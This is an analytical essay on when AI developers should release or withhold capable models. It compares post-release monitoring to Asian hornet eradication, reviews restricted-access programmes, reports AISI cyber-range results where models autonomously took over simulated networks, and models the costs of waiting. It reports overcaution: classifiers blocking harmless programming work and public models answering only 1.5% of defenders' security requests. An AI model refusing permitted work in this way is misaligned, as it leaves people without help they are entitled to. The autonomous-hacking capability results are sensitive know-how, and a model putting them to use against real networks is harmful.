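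Bengio and colleagues describe an evidence dilemma between acting too early and waiting too long for proof, and both sides face it. Better testing before release would help but can't remove the dilemma, and they warn that tests could still miss dangerous abilities. In 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to make biological weapons.

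Delaying a release gives the developer time to run more tests and defenders time to prepare, but it does not show what millions of strangers would try to do with the model. A developer that holds a model back therefore needs a plan for using the time.

### Why early removal works for hornets

Ecologists face the same choice between keeping a species out and removing it after it arrives. Britain relies heavily on removal for the Asian hornet. It had recorded 53 nests and 167 sightings by early September 2026 (Carter, 2026, *Tony Warren cites 53 nests in Asian Hornet Nest Isle Of Wight*). Finding each nest can take a lot of work. In Oldham, searchers used traps, trackers and AI-assisted cameras to find one (Turner, 2026, *Cath Charnock urges reports after Oldham Asian Hornets nest*).

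No total cost for the British response is readily available, but New Zealand's figures give some idea of the effort. Since the hornet turned up in Auckland in October 2025, teams there have destroyed 132 nests and 77 queens, helped by more than 18,000 public reports. The New Zealand Government's *Hornets’ eradication response enters crucial phase* (2026) says that nobody had seen a hornet since April, but that the country needs two years of surveillance without another find before it can declare the species eradicated.

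Finding hornet nests is urgent because colonies produce new queens late in the season. The queens mate, scatter and shelter over the winter before starting their own nests, as News Wire's *Yellow-legged hornet hunt steps up in Auckland* (2026) describes. A team that finds and removes a nest before the queens leave also prevents the nests those queens would have started the next year.

This works only while there are few nests. Suppose searchers can destroy 100 nests a year, and each nest they miss leads to three the next year. If they start with 140 nests, they miss 40, which become 120. They then miss 20, which become 60, and they destroy all of those in the third year. If they start with 160, only 20 more, the number grows to 180, then 240, then 420, and keeps rising.

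Jersey, a small island close to France, seems to be on the wrong side of such a threshold. Officials had found around 690 Asian hornet nests there by mid-September 2026, up from 475 earlier. The scientist in charge of the response said the island was "losing the war", according to *Jersey "losing the war" against Asian hornets* (Jeune, 2026). *Securing the future for UK pollinators* (Saccone, 2026) reports that a British parliamentary inquiry called for a more proactive approach to invasive species.

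Some AI misuse is enough like the hornet that early removal can work. Spam and fraud on a company's own service usually start small, and each case does limited harm. The company can close the accounts and use what it learns from them to catch later ones. Guru and colleagues, for example, used their study of banned accounts to update the classifiers that detect dangerous users.

Other misuse differs in one of three ways:

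- The first case may be the worst. Noticing an engineered epidemic quickly would still save lives, but the developer could not undo the release of the pathogen by closing an account.
- The harm may spread faster than the response. At the peak rate reported for Grok, 6,000 sexual images an hour, one week's delay would mean about a million images, and closing accounts does not remove copies that others have saved.
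- Nobody may be in a position to respond, as with downloaded models.

The hornet was also easier to detect because people knew what to look for, which they can't with unforeseen misuse. Nobody was looking for the greater white-toothed shrew, and it went unidentified in Britain for years. Monitoring after release therefore works best for misuse that someone has already thought of. It can still catch surprises that are easy to see, like GPT-3's medical spam, but rare and subtle misuse could go unnoticed for a long time.

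### Restricted access in practice

Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to give defenders a head start against AI-assisted hacking, and to get some of the benefits of releasing Mythos Preview without most of the risk. The company committed $100 million in usage credits to the project. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, to the original 50 or so. Anthropic estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

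Restricting access has an advantage over a classifier when the misuse is unforeseen. Developers train a classifier to recognise particular kinds of request, so it may miss a kind that nobody considered. Denying a person access prevents every misuse by that person, including those nobody has imagined, but only if the restriction holds. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reports that a handful of outsiders had gained access on the day of the announcement.

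The project clearly helped defenders find flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older model. Fixing flaws in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, was much slower. Anthropic gave these figures for serious flaws on 22 May:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Flaws the model rated as serious | 6,202 |
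| Of these, checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real flaws | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Serious flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Serious flaws patched | 75 |

If the unchecked flaws were as likely to be serious as the checked ones, the model had found almost 3,900 serious flaws, and maintainers had patched about 2% of them. That figure makes patching look a little slower than it was, because Anthropic was still early in the 90 days it normally allows for repairs and had probably missed some patches that maintainers made without announcing them. But some maintainers had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they could not keep up. A longer delay before general release would have helped these projects only if they also had more people to write patches.

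It is harder to tell whether the restriction prevented any attacks. Epoch AI describes one sceptical argument, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests and its launch did not lead to a catastrophe. This is a weak reason to doubt the most alarming predictions, because GPT-5.5 had been out for only about two months and its weights were private, so OpenAI could monitor its use. The absence of a catastrophe could also mean that the restriction had worked.

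Anthropic also could not learn much about misuse from the requests of Glasswing's partners, because they were defenders with a strong interest in behaving well. A gradual release to ordinary users gives better evidence because some of them will misuse the model.

### What caution costs

Defenders outside a restricted programme have to protect themselves without its tools. Anthropic brought about 200 organisations into Glasswing, but estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Those left out include many small organisations with few security staff, which may need the help most.

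Safeguards on a public model can have the same effect. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI's public model, GPT-5.6 Sol, answered 1.5% of requests connected with advanced security work, while a specialised version for vetted defenders answered 95%. Another version for vetted defenders, with some of the public safeguards removed, answered 2%. Answering many of these requests would also help an attacker, so a low rate is not necessarily a mistake. But a defender without the specialised version gets almost no more help with such requests than a member of the public.

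Restrictions also hurt ordinary users. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block some requests that were probably harmless, to reduce the chance of missing harmful ones. In June it added a classifier that flagged even more harmless programming work, in response to a jailbreak that, by Anthropic's account, revealed only capabilities that several weaker models also had. Fable 5's users had meanwhile lost access to the model for 19 days. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

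A developer can reduce these drawbacks by being stricter with some users than with others. OpenAI applied tighter limits to accounts it considered higher-risk when it released Astra in September. This spares most users the tighter limits, but the company has to recognise dangerous accounts, which is difficult when the misuse is new.

Delayed benefits are easier to accept than irreversible harm because most of them still arrive eventually. This is less true in security. If criminals break into a hospital through a flaw that a withheld model would have found, releasing the model later does not help the patients whose treatment was interrupted.

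### How quickly an assessment goes out of date

Both approaches rely on knowing roughly what a model can do, and in 2026 that knowledge became outdated quickly. AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to take over without human help. One range, called The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company and would take a human expert about 20 hours to take over. Another, Cooling Tower, focuses on the technology that controls industrial equipment. The third, Zero Energy, is a company network with much stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

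| Results published | Model | Range | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| April | Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | None |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | All 11 completed runs |
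| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* acknowledged that its test ranges lacked active defenders, so AISI could not tell whether the model could attack a well-defended system. AISI also expected the model to do better with more computing power. Even so, one of its main reassuring results, that the model had not solved Cooling Tower, lasted only about a month. AISI then reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a newer version of the same model had solved it.

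AISI also had to revise its estimates of the pace of progress. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened this to 4.7 months, and the next two leading models beat even that trend. Over a year, doubling every eight months means a 2.8-fold increase and doubling every 4.7 months means a 5.9-fold increase, so anyone who planned defences using the first estimate would have been badly behind within a year.

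AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the cyber test range Zero Energy with a security company, and the models solved it on their first attempt. The fastest run took just over five hours and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer", as quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). AFP reported that progress had caught the institute off guard, in *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (Geo News, 2026).

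AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) notes that the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result does not show what a member of the public could do with them. A setup error also gave the models extra starting access, and nobody was defending the network. These limitations don't explain why the range was solved sooner than expected, because earlier models had similar advantages on easier ranges.

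A company that runs its own model can retest it after each update and tighten the safeguards if the results change. If it publishes the weights, its assessment needs to hold for as long as people use the copies, even after they add better tools or more computing power. Other companies' progress also matters. In July, AISI found that the best downloadable models were four to seven months behind the leading private ones at hacking. If that gap held, a downloadable model could match GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027. AISI warns, however, that its estimate does not predict whether downloadable models will repeat the largest recent jumps.

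### When the better choice changes

In an invented example, a developer has to choose between releasing a model now and waiting 20 weeks. Waiting would cost users $5 million a week in lost benefits, or $100 million in total.

Without safeguards, misuse would cause $50 million of everyday harm a week, plus a one in 1,000 chance each week of a disaster. The developer's safeguards block all the misuse it foresaw. The rest continues until the developer detects it and puts a stop to it, so:

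expected loss from release = share not foreseen × weeks until detection × ($50 million + cost of a disaster ÷ 1,000)

In the example, the extra testing and preparation done while waiting would cut the loss to half of what it would be if the model were released now. The total cost of waiting is therefore $100 million plus the remaining half of the loss.

| Share foreseen | Weeks until detection | Cost of a disaster | Total cost of releasing now | Total cost of waiting | Better choice |
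|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 | $10 billion | $60 million | $130 million | Release |
| 20% | 5 | $10 billion | $240 million | $220 million | Wait |
| 80% | 20 | $10 billion | $240 million | $220 million | Wait |
| 80% | 5 | $200 billion | $250 million | $225 million | Wait |
| 80% | 1 | $200 billion | $50 million | $125 million | Release |

Each of the middle three rows changes one number from the first row, and each change reverses the decision. As with the refusal threshold for plants, the decision depends on how the harm compares with the benefit given up. In the last row, fast detection makes up for a larger possible disaster, but only because the example spreads the risk evenly over time. If the disaster were likely to come on the first day, detecting it a week later would not help.

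No developer knows what share of misuse it has foreseen, but it can calculate how large that share must be for releasing now to be the better choice. If the potential disaster is a $10 billion one and misuse takes five weeks to detect, the developer needs to have foreseen at least a third of the misuse. If detection takes 20 weeks, it needs to have foreseen about 83%. Better monitoring shortens detection, so the decision depends less on how good the forecast is.

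The result also depends heavily on what waiting achieves. If the developer learned nothing during the delay and defenders did not prepare, waiting would cost $100 million and prevent no harm, so releasing now would be better in every row of the table. This is the strongest form of OpenAI's argument. If defenders used the time to fix most of the flaws an attacker would exploit, waiting would be worth more than the table shows.

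A staged release can do better than either choice. In the second row, suppose the developer gives the model to 10% of its users for five weeks, finds all the unforeseen misuse among them and blocks it before everyone else gets access. The expected loss falls from $240 million to $24 million, but the other 90% of users lose $22.5 million in benefits, for a total of about $47 million. This assumes that the early users, unlike the partners in Glasswing, include people who would misuse the model, and that their misuse is typical of what would follow.

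Once a model's weights can be downloaded, people can remove its safeguards and nobody can end the misuse. In the example, if the model stayed in use for a year with none of the misuse blocked, the expected loss would be $3.1 billion even with the smaller disaster. A staged release would not help much, because one early user could pass the weights to everyone else. The loss from releasing the weights would be far smaller if people could already download an equally capable model, since most of the misuse would happen anyway, but that isn't the case for the first developer to publish weights with a dangerous new ability.
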